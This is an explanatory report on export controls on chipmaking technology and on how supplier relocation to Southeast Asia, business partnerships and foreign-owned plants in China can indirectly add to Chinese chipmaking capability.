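# How supplier relocation and business partnerships can indirectly strengthen Chinese chipmaking under export controls

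## What the export controls cover and what counts as an indirect benefit

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information may leave a country or reach certain buyers. Since 2018 the United States has used them to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, from Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the American system. The Netherlands and Japan, where several of the leading machine makers are based, have adopted narrower controls.

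Export controls work best on sales, where an official can approve or refuse the shipment of a machine from one firm to another. But Chinese firms can also gain chipmaking ability through ordinary business decisions. A parts supplier may move its plant from China to Malaysia, and its former staff may then join a Chinese competitor. A foreign chipmaker may run a factory in China for years. A company may license its patents to a Chinese firm, form a joint venture with it, or send engineers to maintain its machines. All of this can be lawful, and some of it makes Chinese chipmakers more capable. Where these gains arise depends on how chips are made and whom chipmakers rely on.

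### How a chip is made, and by whom

Chipmaking starts with design. Engineers lay out the circuits in electronic design automation (EDA) software, whose leading suppliers include the American firms Cadence and Synopsys. Engineers also often use ready-made blocks of circuitry bought from other companies. Many design firms own no factory. Nvidia, the American designer of AI processors, pays TSMC of Taiwan to make its chips. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics group, did the same until the US government intervened in 2020.

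The factory, or fab, builds the circuit in layers on a silicon wafer. A deposition tool lays down a thin film. The fab coats the film with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it through a mask. An etching tool then cuts the pattern into the film with plasma, and for some layers an ion implanter fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Cleaning and inspection tools work between these steps, and the cycle repeats many times. The industry names each generation of the process by a length in nanometres. The length is more a label than a measurement, but a smaller number means a denser chip. US rules classify logic chips (processors rather than memory) as advanced if they are made at the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or below.

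Five firms hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market for chipmaking machines, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee. They are Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Chinese fabs depend on Dutch and Japanese makers for advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the next best type. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has no EUV machines. It reaches the 7-nanometre generation by multipatterning, exposing a layer several times on a DUV machine to get finer lines than one exposure could print.

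In the last stage, packaging, a firm cuts up the wafer, mounts the chips and tests them. This stage has become as important as the earlier ones for AI processors, because advanced packaging joins the processor closely to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a processor with slow memory spends much of its time idle until data arrives. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an industry estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the supply of HBM.

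Chinese chipmaking depends on foreign firms most heavily for its tools. In 2023, by McGuire's figures, Chinese toolmakers held 14 percent of their home market and 3.2 percent of the world market. They buy many of their components, such as vacuum pumps and power generators, from Japan and the United States. Chinese fabs also need foreign toolmakers' engineers, and McGuire judged that China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's servicing. In memory, Huawei was getting its HBM from the three foreign suppliers, mainly Samsung, when the United States moved to stop that trade in December 2024.

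McGuire also estimated that a hypothetical fab using only Chinese equipment could probably manage no better than the 90-nanometre process, which dates from 2004. He helped develop the controls in government and argues for tighter ones. Existing Chinese fabs reach 7 nanometres by combining domestic and foreign tools.

### The official reasons

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces the controls to concerns about Beijing's drive for a self-sufficient chip industry and its policy of military-civil fusion, which aims to use commercial advances in chips and AI for military purposes. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible.

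The latest official statement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is more specific about AI. It justifies the rule, in force since 19 November 2026, on the grounds that large amounts of computing power can train and run AI models for military and intelligence work, including the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. McGuire adds autonomous systems and the simulation of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. This argument does not depend on tracing a particular chip to a particular weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese policy obscures which organisations are military and which are civilian. This makes it difficult to approve only harmless customers, which favours limiting the total supply.

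The US government has also wanted American companies to keep earning money in China. CSIS counts continued sales of less advanced technology among the strategic aims of the controls, so much remains unrestricted. The Congressional Research Service lists older-generation technology, materials, research and development, open-source technology and even training for Chinese staff. Most indirect channels involve these unrestricted areas.

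### How the controls work

The simplest kind of control applies to specific goods, software and technology, which BIS lists on the Commerce Control List. Sellers need a licence to ship a tool anywhere in China if it is useful only for advanced chips, and BIS reviews most of these applications with a presumption of denial. Many other tools are used on both old and new production lines, and BIS restricts these only for particular buyers and uses.

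The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses the Entity List to control exports to named organisations. It lists those it reasonably believes to be involved, or at significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send a listed organisation the items specified in its entry needs a licence. Huawei, SMIC and the memory maker YMTC are on the list. CXMT, which leads China's effort to make HBM, was not when McGuire testified in November 2025. A September 2025 rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but BIS suspended it during trade talks with China, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. BIS can also impose restrictions without writing a rule, by sending letters to individual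 exporters. In April 2026 it used such letters to tell toolmakers to stop some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, according to The Standard's *US orders chip equipment companies to halt some shipments*.

End-use controls depend on what the buyer does with the goods. Since October 2022, American firms have been barred from knowingly supplying nearly all goods and services to Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, whether or not the fab is on a list, and American engineers have stopped servicing machines there. The knowledge requirement weakens this rule. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei, YMTC and others kept buying American equipment through shell companies and partner firms that deceived the sellers. BIS has since put more of the burden on manufacturers. Foundries (contract chipmakers) and packaging firms must now presume that certain advanced chips from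 designers without American approval are controlled, and the rule of November 2026 leaves them fewer ways to rebut that presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

Two more rules extend American controls to goods made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, summarised in *De minimis Regulation*, a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, a foreign-made product can come under US controls if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's formula divides the value of that content by the value of the finished product and multiplies by 100. The threshold is usually 25 percent, but for some products it is zero. If a firm assembles an inspection machine in Malaysia with $800,000 of controlled American parts and sells it for $4 million, the share is 20 percent, so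 under the usual threshold the rule does not apply. With $1.2 million of such parts, the share is 30 percent, and US controls apply to the sale.

The foreign direct product rule covers products based on how they were made, regardless of what they contain. It has several versions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* describes the one for Huawei and certain other Entity List companies, under which a foreign firm needs an American licence if two conditions are met. First, the firm made the product directly from specified American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment derives from American technology. Second, the firm knows that one of those companies is a party to the deal or will use the product in its own equipment. The United States used this version to stop TSMC, a Taiwanese company working in Taiwan, from making Huawei's chips.

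The German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to a penalty of about $36 million under the same rule, after two of its German subsidiaries supplied Huawei with sensors and automotive software. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), BIS found that Bosch's small American compliance team lacked the expertise to deal with the rule when it appeared in 2020.

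In December 2024 BIS extended this logic to chipmaking tools that contain even one chip made with American equipment. CSIS points out that this could in principle cover every chipmaking tool in the world. However, BIS exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea, so the largest foreign toolmakers still export from home under their own governments' rules. Congress may change that through the MATCH Act, which would push allies to restrict more of their tool sales. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the act was in the text of the annual defence bill published on 8 December 2026. The bill had not yet become law.

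| Date | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | BIS puts the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List, the first Chinese chipmaker to lose free access to American tools | McGuire |
| 2019 | The Dutch government, at American urging, blocks exports of EUV machines to China | McGuire |
| 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made for Huawei, and adds SMIC to the Entity List | Congressional Research Service |
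| October 2022 | BIS controls advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, and restricts supplies to advanced fabs | Congressional Research Service |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the thresholds after Nvidia designs chips that fall just below them | Congressional Research Service |
| December 2024 | BIS adds HBM and more tools, widens the foreign direct product rule, and lists 140 more organisations | Congressional Research Service |
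| January to May 2025 | BIS issues a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, then announces its withdrawal | Miller & Chevalier |
| September 2025 | BIS ends, from the close of the year, the standing permission for named Samsung and SK Hynix plants in China to receive American equipment | Congressional Research Service |
| January 2026 | BIS eases its licence policy for some advanced chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review | Miller & Chevalier |
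| November 2026 | BIS restricts Chinese companies' remote use of AI chips in foreign data centres | Bureau of Industry and Security |

### What counts as an indirect benefit

An indirect benefit is a gain in Chinese chipmaking capability that comes from a relocation or a contract between firms, rather than from the sale of a controlled item to a restricted buyer. For example, the American chip designer AMD formed a joint venture with Chinese partners in 2016 and adapted its x86 processor architecture for it. The partners gained a design to work with before BIS added them to the Entity List.

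Public debate often fails to distinguish such cases from lawful direct sales. Dutch rules still allow ASML to sell some DUV machines to Chinese fabs, which can use them to make advanced chips. These sales may increase Chinese capability more than any contract does, but a government that objects can simply add the machine to its control list.

Illegal diversion is a separate category, in which a restricted buyer obtains a controlled product by concealment or a seller ships one without the required licence. According to the Congressional Research Service, Huawei got TSMC to make its Ascend AI chips by going through other design firms. The law already forbids such diversion but is hard to enforce.

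Chinese firms would have made some progress anyway. Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, began developing 7-nanometre chips in 2025 with support from SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker backed by Huawei. The Standard reported plans for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. This progress came mostly from Chinese money and engineering, but foreign machines probably played some part at Hua Hong, since American officials ordered a halt to tool shipments to the group.

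The main difficulty with the idea of an indirect benefit is separating it from progress Chinese firms would have made anyway. Its size is the difference between what those firms can do and what they could have done without the relocation or contract in question. Suppose a Chinese fab masters a process in 2026 with a foreign partner's help and would have mastered it alone in 2028. The benefit is having that process two years earlier. Nobody can observe when the fab would have succeeded alone, so every estimate of an indirect benefit contains a guess.

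Relocating production does not by itself make a resulting gain indirect. Applied Materials moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after a customer's addition to the Entity List threatened its business, and then shipped tools from there to the customer without licences. Its staff had applied a test from customs law and concluded that the Korean work made the machines foreign, but BIS treated them as American products throughout. According to Miller & Chevalier, the company agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, which was twice the value of the transactions and the legal maximum. The customer's gain was direct, because these were unlicensed sales of controlled machines routed through South Korea.

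### What can pass through an indirect channel

Money and orders are the most common indirect benefits. When a foreign toolmaker buys valves from a Chinese workshop, the payments cover the workshop's machines and wages, and steady orders give it a reason to expand. The workshop can then sell to Chinese toolmakers too.

Physical capacity means buildings, clean rooms, power and gas supplies, and installed tools. A foreign-owned fab in China adds to the number of chips made there while it operates. If the owner sells it, a local buyer may get a working site years sooner than it could have built one.

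Know-how is practical knowledge of how to run a process, which people learn by working with those who have it. For example, an etching machine must stop at the right atomic layer across billions of features. Experienced engineers can often tell an operator which settings achieve this on a given product and what to try when the share of working chips falls. An operator does not learn these things just by owning the machine. The engineers' knowledge may spread beyond the original deal as they change jobs or serve other customers, an effect economists call spillover.

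Legal rights matter most to a firm that already has the skill to use an invention. Its engineers may learn nothing from a patent licence, but the licence lets the firm use the invention without risking a lawsuit, which can determine whether it sells abroad or only at home.

Qualification is the set of tests that a supplier must pass before a chipmaker or toolmaker will buy its product for production. A bad valve can spoil wafers worth far more than the valve, so buyers are slow to try new suppliers. A supplier that has satisfied a demanding foreign customer can use that as evidence with the next customer, and it has usually improved its product by finding out why earlier samples failed.

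### Why rules for shipments fit some of these badly

American export law regulates items. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.3 Items subject to the EAR* (2019), part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that BIS enforces, covers items in the United States, items of American origin anywhere, and foreign-made items with enough American content. A chipmaking tool fits these categories well, but orders placed with a Chinese supplier do not, although a separate US programme restricts some investment in Chinese chipmaking. Know-how, legal rights and qualification also fall outside the EAR, each for a different reason.

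The export controls cover some know-how as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines "release" of technology to include spoken exchanges and even letting a foreigner inspect equipment, if the inspection reveals controlled technology. Explaining an American process recipe to someone in Shanghai can therefore need a licence. But the information must itself fall under the regulations, and the skill that a Korean or Taiwanese engineer has built up over twenty years at home may include little that does. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also exempts published technology. Even when the rules do apply, conversations don't pass through customs, where officials could check them. The 2022 ban on servicing by Americans avoids some of these problems because it applies to what people do, but it does not bind the Dutch and Japanese engineers who were still working at advanced Chinese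 fabs when McGuire testified.

A patent is a published document, and under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* the technology in it is not subject to export controls. A company that licenses a patent to a Chinese firm gives up its right to sue the firm for using the invention, and need not ship or disclose anything. If the agreement also includes unpublished drawings or technical support, those may require an export licence, but the patent licence itself does not.

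A Chinese supplier can benefit from qualifying with a foreign toolmaker without receiving anything that export rules control. For example, a Chinese maker of ceramic parts sends samples to a toolmaker in Singapore, which tests them and sends back an approval. Detailed drawings or a technical explanation of why a sample failed could count as controlled technology, but the approval alone does not. That approval is often worth more to the supplier than the first order. BIS cannot undo a supplier's qualification, although it can block later shipments of a machine.

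## Suppliers that move out of China to Southeast Asia

A Chinese parts maker that has qualified as a supplier to a foreign toolmaker could lose valuable business if the toolmaker decides to buy less from China. It can sometimes keep the contract by moving production to Malaysia, Singapore or Vietnam. Customs records may then list a part as Malaysian, for example, even if the owner, the production method and many of the inputs are still Chinese. Whether China gains depends on what the parent company keeps and what it would have lost by staying in China.

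### How a supplier moves

A supplier's move usually starts with a request from a customer. Hongrita, a Hong Kong maker of precision moulds, opened a factory in 2019 in Penang, a Malaysian state with a large electronics industry. An executive told the state-owned China Daily that customers with plants nearby had asked for local production (Li, 2026, *Chinese smart manufacturing a big hit across Asia*). In Vietnam, too, suppliers often follow large customers such as Samsung, Foxconn and BYD, according to Global Neighbours' *Chinese Chipmakers Look to Malaysia to Sidestep U.S. Tariffs*.

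Export controls give suppliers another reason to leave China. Fulcrum's *Southeast Asia and the Chip Wars* cites reports that many of the Chinese companies setting up in Penang supply components to American firms, which can no longer buy them directly from China because of the controls.

The supplier then has to reproduce its factory. KFM Kingdom Holdings, a Hong Kong company that makes metal cases for server cabinets, set up its plant in Penang in about 75 days by copying its production lines in Suzhou, near Shanghai. It brought in experienced technicians from mainland China to train local workers. KFM has to import all its raw materials, and its Penang manager told Li that the plant costs 20 percent more to run than the one in Suzhou. The company's newer Penang business, Kingdom BSL, makes custom metal parts, mostly for the semiconductor industry.

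Chinese ownership and Chinese inputs do not always go together. A Malaysian-owned workshop may pay Chinese suppliers for most of its parts. A Chinese-owned one may buy locally, but its profits still go to China, along with whatever it learns from its customers.

### What the parent company keeps

When a supplier relocates, its customers are usually the most valuable thing it can keep. The new site will normally have to qualify too, but a supplier that already makes the part to the buyer's standard has a large head start over a newcomer. The parent company still receives the revenue from those orders, minus what it spends in Malaysia.

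Forehope Electronic, a Chinese company that packages and tests chips for design firms, shows how much a supplier may invest to win foreign orders. It earned 18 percent of its revenue abroad in 2024, up from 7 percent the year before. According to *China's Forehope Electronic to Invest USD300 Million Building IC Packaging, Testing Plant* (Tang, 2026), the company announced a 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) plant in Penang in January 2026, citing closer ties with major overseas clients as one reason. The plant would cost more than three times Forehope's 2024 overseas revenue, and the project was still in preparation when announced.

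Suppliers that move to Southeast Asia may keep their more advanced work in China. Forehope's plan for Penang covers power modules and chips for connected devices. Five months later, the company announced a 10.3 billion yuan plant for high-end products in Yuyao, its home city in eastern China, according to Yicai's *China's Forehope Electronic Pops After Unveiling Plan for USD1.5 Billion High-End Chip* (2026). Earnings from a plant like the one in Penang could help pay for such expansion, although Forehope has not linked the two projects.

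Learning is harder to trace. The new plant can pass on whatever it learns during qualification to the parent's engineers in China. Distance is not much of an obstacle. An official of the Hong Kong Productivity Council, which helped KFM automate its plants, told Li that a company can manage an overseas production line remotely in real time. The parent could then use what it learns to make better parts for Chinese toolmakers, which now import many of their parts.

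This may be the most important benefit for Chinese chipmaking, but the KFM case does not demonstrate it, because the know-how was about sheet metal and moved out of China, from Suzhou to Penang.

### What American toolmakers demanded

By 2024, some American toolmakers wanted their suppliers to do more than relocate. According to unnamed people cited in a November 2024 Wall Street Journal report, Applied Materials and Lam Research told suppliers to find alternatives to certain Chinese components or risk losing the toolmakers' business. They also said suppliers could not have Chinese investors or shareholders. tonyget reposted the report on the industry forum SemiWiki in *U.S. Chip Toolmakers Move to Cut China From Supply Chains*. Lam responded that it follows US export controls, and Applied said it identifies alternative sources to make sure components are available.

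Applied and Lam gave these instructions verbally, according to the Journal, but Tsai's *Applied Materials, Lam Research reportedly urge suppliers to phase out China-sourced components* reports that they also put them in writing. China was the largest customer of both companies, so they had good reason to avoid a public announcement. Veeco, a smaller toolmaker in New York state, sent its vendors a written directive to take on no new Chinese suppliers and to phase out existing ones by the end of 2025.

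The demands followed a 2023 Commerce Department rule that required American toolmakers to get a licence before sharing technical details and plans with Chinese suppliers. The department gave them a temporary licence for their existing suppliers, due to expire at the end of 2025. In the summer of 2024 it clarified that the rule also applied to suppliers outside China if their parent company was in China. The toolmakers' reported ban on Chinese shareholders was stricter than the rule, because a company can have a few Chinese shareholders without a Chinese parent.

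The Journal reported that US officials feared reliance on Chinese parts would give Beijing leverage in a crisis. The licence requirement also limits what suppliers can learn, because a workshop almost always needs to see the drawings to make a precision part for an American machine.

Shenyang Fortune Precision Equipment, a Chinese supplier to Applied Materials, opened a factory in Singapore in 2024, close to Applied's office there, expecting to serve Applied and other foreign customers. By November the factory still had no authorisation to supply Applied because of its Chinese backing. One of its managers said that it also aimed to serve equipment makers elsewhere in the world. Without authorisation, the factory stands to miss out on substantial business, as Applied has more than doubled its advanced clean-room capacity in Singapore with a new $500 million campus.

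### Registered in Singapore, manufacturing in Malaysia

Other Chinese suppliers have tried to change their corporate structure as well as their location. An executive at a Chinese components maker told the Journal that his company had set up a holding company in Singapore, which was considering a joint venture with a Malaysian firm. The venture would make precision components in Malaysia so that the group could keep supplying American customers. If the Malaysian partner held a majority, the owners could argue that the plant had no Chinese parent, but a toolmaker that refuses suppliers with any Chinese shareholders would still reject it.

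*Chinese firms tap Singapore-Malaysia model to shed 'Made in China' label* (Shu, 2026) describes a growing number of Chinese technology and chip companies that set up a corporate entity in Singapore and manufacture in Malaysia. But a Singapore registration is weak evidence that a company wants to hide its ownership. Lin, of the investment firm Hopu, told Global Neighbours that American and European companies were also putting their headquarters in Singapore and their research teams and data centres in Malaysia. The Singaporean and Malaysian governments both offer incentives for doing so.

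Many Chinese companies have moved into Malaysia openly. Forehope announced its Penang plant to investors under its own name. Tongfu Microelectronics, a Chinese packaging company, has been expanding the Penang plant it acquired from AMD, according to DIGITIMES. Singapore EDB's *Singapore wins more investments from major chipmakers* mentions new investment in Malaysia by ATX Semiconductor, another Chinese packaging and testing firm. The same source puts Malaysia's share of the world's chip packaging and testing at around 13 percent, second to China's 38 percent.

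In some of these arrangements, the Chinese company is the customer. The Star's *Chinese firms look to Malaysia for assembly of high-end chips* (2023) reported that Chinese firms were seeking Malaysian companies to assemble their chips. An investor in two Chinese chip startups said assembly outside China could also make the chips easier to sell in other markets. xFusion, a former Huawei unit, announced a partnership with the Malaysian company NationGate to make servers with graphics processors, which are used for AI. StarFive, a Shanghai chip company, was building a design centre in Penang.

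Such deals could help Chinese AI more directly than a metal-parts factory does, but they have become harder to arrange because BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are controlled.

If a company splits itself between Singapore and Malaysia, American licensing requirements still depend on its parent company. Some customers still object to any Chinese shareholder, and production may cost more than it did in China. The company must also comply with Malaysian and Singaporean law.

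### What a departing foreign plant leaves behind

Foreign companies have also been moving production out of China. When they leave, their technicians may take their know-how to a Chinese competitor, and a local firm may take over their buildings. The companies may sell machines that are too old or too expensive to move, and their remaining customers in China will look for another supplier, often a local one.

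Export controls cover some of what a supplier leaves behind when it moves out of China. American machines remain subject to US rules wherever they are, so the owner may need a licence to sell a used one to a company on a US export-control list, even if both are in the same city. Engineers are free to change jobs as long as they do not pass on controlled technology. The rules do not cover empty factory buildings.

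There is little public evidence of how often Chinese chipmakers benefit in these ways. In one documented case, the supplier expanded into Southeast Asia while keeping its plant in China. BTU International, an American maker of ovens for soldering electronic components, said it would begin shipping from Singapore in October 2025. It said the expansion would let its Shanghai plant increase production and add new product lines for markets without tariff restrictions. If the plan works, the plant's Chinese workers will have more work and new products to learn. But BTU still owns the plant, so Chinese companies gain its know-how only if staff leave or local suppliers learn it.

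Some foreign companies would have reduced their Chinese operations even without export controls. *Global Supply Chains* (Alfaro and Chor, 2023) found from a database of project announcements that foreign investment in new Chinese factories, including in semiconductors, has been declining since the 2008 financial crisis. It suggested rising wages, restrictions on foreign ownership and concerns about intellectual property as likely causes. A Chinese firm that takes over such a company's site may gain from it, but it would be wrong to attribute that gain to the controls.

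### What trade statistics show

Chip suppliers' moves are part of a much larger shift in trade. In 2018 and 2019 the United States put tariffs on a large share of Chinese goods, and many buyers turned to other countries. Alfaro and Chor call this the "great reallocation". Using United Nations trade records, they found that China's share of US goods imports fell from 21.6 percent in 2017 to 16.5 percent in 2022, while Vietnam's share doubled to about 4 percent.

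They then tested whether Vietnam had replaced China in the same products. For each product category, they compared the change in China's share of US imports between 2017 and 2022 with the change in Vietnam's share, controlling for the change in Vietnam's share over the previous five years. Vietnam's share tended to rise most in the products where China's fell most. A fall of five percentage points in China's share of a product was associated with a 9.8 percent rise in the price of imports from Vietnam.

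Vietnam bought more from China over the same period. Chinese goods rose from 26 percent of its imports in 2010 to about 40 percent by 2022, and integrated circuits were among the main items. This suggests that the United States still depends on China through Vietnam, though national totals don't show whether the Chinese parts Vietnam imports end up in the goods it exports to America. Vietnam might be using them in products for its own growing market.

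*Just passing through?* (Zou and Gong, 2026) uses records of individual shipments to follow 1,360 firms in Vietnam that had exported to the United States in 2017, before the tariffs. Zou and Gong measured each firm's exposure as the average US tariff increase on Chinese versions of its products, weighted by the value of its exports. For example, if the tariff on Chinese goods rose by 25 percentage points for products that made up 60 percent of a firm's exports, and did not change for the rest, the firm's exposure was 15 points. Firms with high exposure had the most to gain from replacing Chinese exporters.

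These firms increased their imports of Chinese parts and materials by 85 percent relative to less exposed firms, and their exports of finished goods to the United States by 126 percent. Some of the growth was transshipment, in which a firm imports finished Chinese goods and sends them on to the United States. Transshipment began in the third quarter of 2018, but processing of Chinese parts into new goods grew sharply only after the United States raised a major set of tariffs to 25 percent in May 2019. The exposed firms also bought 48 percent more from suppliers inside Vietnam, but many of those suppliers had imported their own inputs from China.

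Evidence from other countries supports this. Luo, Kang and Di (2025), in *Global Supply Chain Reallocation and Shift under Triple Crises*, examined monthly trade between the United States, China and their top 20 partners from 2016 to 2023 for triangular trade, in which China sold more to a country while the United States bought more from it. In the 15 months after the tariffs began, Vietnam showed this pattern in four of the nine sectors studied. From February 2022 to December 2023, Vietnam showed it in six sectors and Thailand in five.

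Luo and colleagues also used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate where the value in exports comes from. They found that Chinese goods sold to Southeast Asia increasingly became inputs for those countries' own exports. They acknowledge that they inferred the triangle from national trade flows and did not observe individual companies. Garred and Yuan used company data and found that Chinese manufacturing investment also increasingly went to the countries gaining US market share.

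These studies provide much less evidence about semiconductors. Alfaro and Chor examine a semiconductor sector that combines chips, other electronic components and chipmaking machinery. China's share of US imports also fell in this sector, but some of the notable gains went to rich economies such as Taiwan, whose growth in chips had little to do with Chinese suppliers opening plants abroad. Luo and colleagues used categories so broad that chips are grouped with televisions and hair dryers.

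Zou and Gong found no significant increase in processing in Vietnam for capital goods, which include production machinery and are the closest category to chipmaking tools. They attribute this to the limits of Vietnam's supply base. Their data end in 2019, and Malaysia and Singapore have much stronger chip industries, so the result does not rule out a later shift to those countries.

Trade statistics also record where a product was shipped from, not who owns the factory. A memory chip shipped from China to Vietnam may come from a Samsung or SK Hynix plant. More of this trade would increase activity in China, but much of the profit would go to South Korea.

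### The case that relocation hurts China

A move to Southeast Asia also takes work away from China. KFM employs about 260 people in Penang and plans to expand there by half. Malaysian workers are learning to run its machines, and local firms may learn from those workers. Engineers who leave the Penang plant are more likely to join a Malaysian competitor than a Chinese one.

Much of the disagreement about whether these moves help or hurt China comes from using different baselines. Suppose a Suzhou company sells parts to an American toolmaker, which then insists on production outside China, so the company moves the work to Penang. China has lost jobs and orders for local subcontractors compared with the year before, but it has kept a customer, the profits and some of the learning that it would have lost with the contract. Losing the contract is the right baseline for judging the supplier's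 decision, because continuing as before was no longer possible. The year before the move is a better baseline for judging the whole policy of pushing production out of China.

A Chinese supplier that moves may still lose the work to competitors, which own many of the new plants in the region. The industry association SEMI (2026) lists the American companies Intel and Amkor and the South Korean company Hana Micron among those expanding chip packaging in Vietnam. The Taiwanese company Chipbond (2026) has opened a plant in Penang that cost nearly $200 million, and KYEC (2026), also Taiwanese, has opened a testing plant in Singapore.

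More recent trade figures strengthen the case that China is losing business. *An Anatomy of the Great Reallocation in US Supply Chain Trade* (Alfaro and Chor, 2025) puts China's share of US imports at 13 percent in 2024 and about 9 percent by July 2025, close to its 2001 level. From 2021 the losses spread to goods for which buyers and suppliers have to invest in a long relationship. Components that need lengthy qualification seem to fit that description, and a Chinese supplier that loses such a customer may struggle to win it back. The paper also cites evidence that Vietnam's exports to the United States include significant value added in Vietnam, so the country is doing more than relabelling Chinese goods.

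Some leading chipmakers are now turning away from Chinese-owned suppliers wherever they operate. TSMC has excluded Chinese equipment from its 2-nanometre production lines, according to sources cited in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Look Beyond Chinese Tool and Component Suppliers* (2026). It had previously used etching tools from the Chinese company AMEC in advanced production. AMEC therefore loses sales and the chance to learn from one of the industry's most demanding customers.

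Samsung and SK Hynix are looking for alternatives to equipment from Mattson Technology, which began as an American company. Chinese investors bought it in 2016, and it now belongs to an investment company owned by the Beijing city government. Mattson is not on the Entity List, but its customers have to consider that BIS might add it. Chinese ownership may not be the only reason for its falling share of new orders, which some assessments also blame on weaker performance and less competitive prices.

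The two Korean chipmakers have also reportedly asked their suppliers to avoid selling the same products to Chinese chipmakers where possible. TrendForce quotes the head of one supplier as saying that the concern has shifted from technology leaks to the risk of disruption. A supplier that agrees can no longer help a Chinese fab with a product it developed for Samsung.

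## Foreign-owned chip plants and suppliers inside China

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC own large chip plants in China. No Chinese partner has a right to see how these plants work, as one might in a joint venture, and the profits belong to the foreign parent. Chinese chipmakers can still gain from them. Their engineers may leave for Chinese employers. The plants may approve Chinese tools and materials, making those products easier to sell elsewhere. Firms that open nearby to supply chemicals or repairs may also serve the area's other fabs.

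### What the plants make and why they are in China

Samsung's plant in Xi'an, in north-western China, makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data in phones, laptops and data centres when the power is off. SK Hynix makes NAND in the port city of Dalian, at a plant it agreed to buy from Intel in 2020. SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, near Shanghai, makes DRAM, the faster working memory that a processor uses while it runs. AI processors use HBM, which consists of stacked DRAM chips, so skill in DRAM matters more for them than skill in NAND. TSMC's plant in Nanjing makes 16- and 28-nanometre logic chips for other companies.

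The estimates for 2026 in TrendForce's *U.S. Export Curbs Backfire?* (2026) indicate that the two Korean companies depend heavily on their Chinese plants. TSMC depends much less on its Nanjing plant.

| Plant | Product | Share of the owner's output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 30 to 35 percent of its NAND | TrendForce |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 30 to 35 percent of its DRAM | TrendForce |
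| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | 35 to 40 percent of its NAND | TrendForce |
| TSMC, Nanjing | Logic chips | About 3 percent of its capacity | Taiwan's economy ministry, 2025 |

Foreign memory makers run plants in China partly to be near customers. Chinese factories assemble many of the world's phones and computers, and a memory maker with a plant in the country can deliver quickly and send engineers when a chip has problems in a new product. Samsung and SK Hynix together supplied about half of China's NAND market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Omdia cited in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진* (권, 2026). The plants also export. Samsung told Reuters that it was upgrading its Xi'an plant to meet demand from customers around the world, including American ones.

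According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese government also uses state financing and other policies to attract selected foreign business across the chip supply chain, but restricts foreign firms' access to the market once Chinese firms can do the same work.

### How the plants get American tools

The American controls of October 2022 could have crippled the Korean plants, which rely heavily on etching tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research. BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix a waiver soon after publishing the controls, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). A year later, BIS replaced the waiver with a lasting permission under its "validated end-user" (VEU) programme.

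Validated End-User (VEU) status applies to a named company at named sites. Once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved the sites and a list of eligible items, suppliers can ship those items there without applying for a licence each time. BIS's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) updated the eligible items for Samsung and SK Hynix, effective 17 October 2023. BIS said it had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid harmful disruption to chip supply chains. The programme was also open to Chinese companies such as the toolmaker AMEC, which had VEU status until December 2024. The Congressional Research Service says this status made it easier for AMEC to buy sensitive American goods.

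In August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would end validated end-user status for foreign-owned chip plants in China, which it called a "Biden-era loophole". Its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew that status from the Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian plants, effective 31 December. TSMC said its Nanjing plant would lose the status on the same day, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

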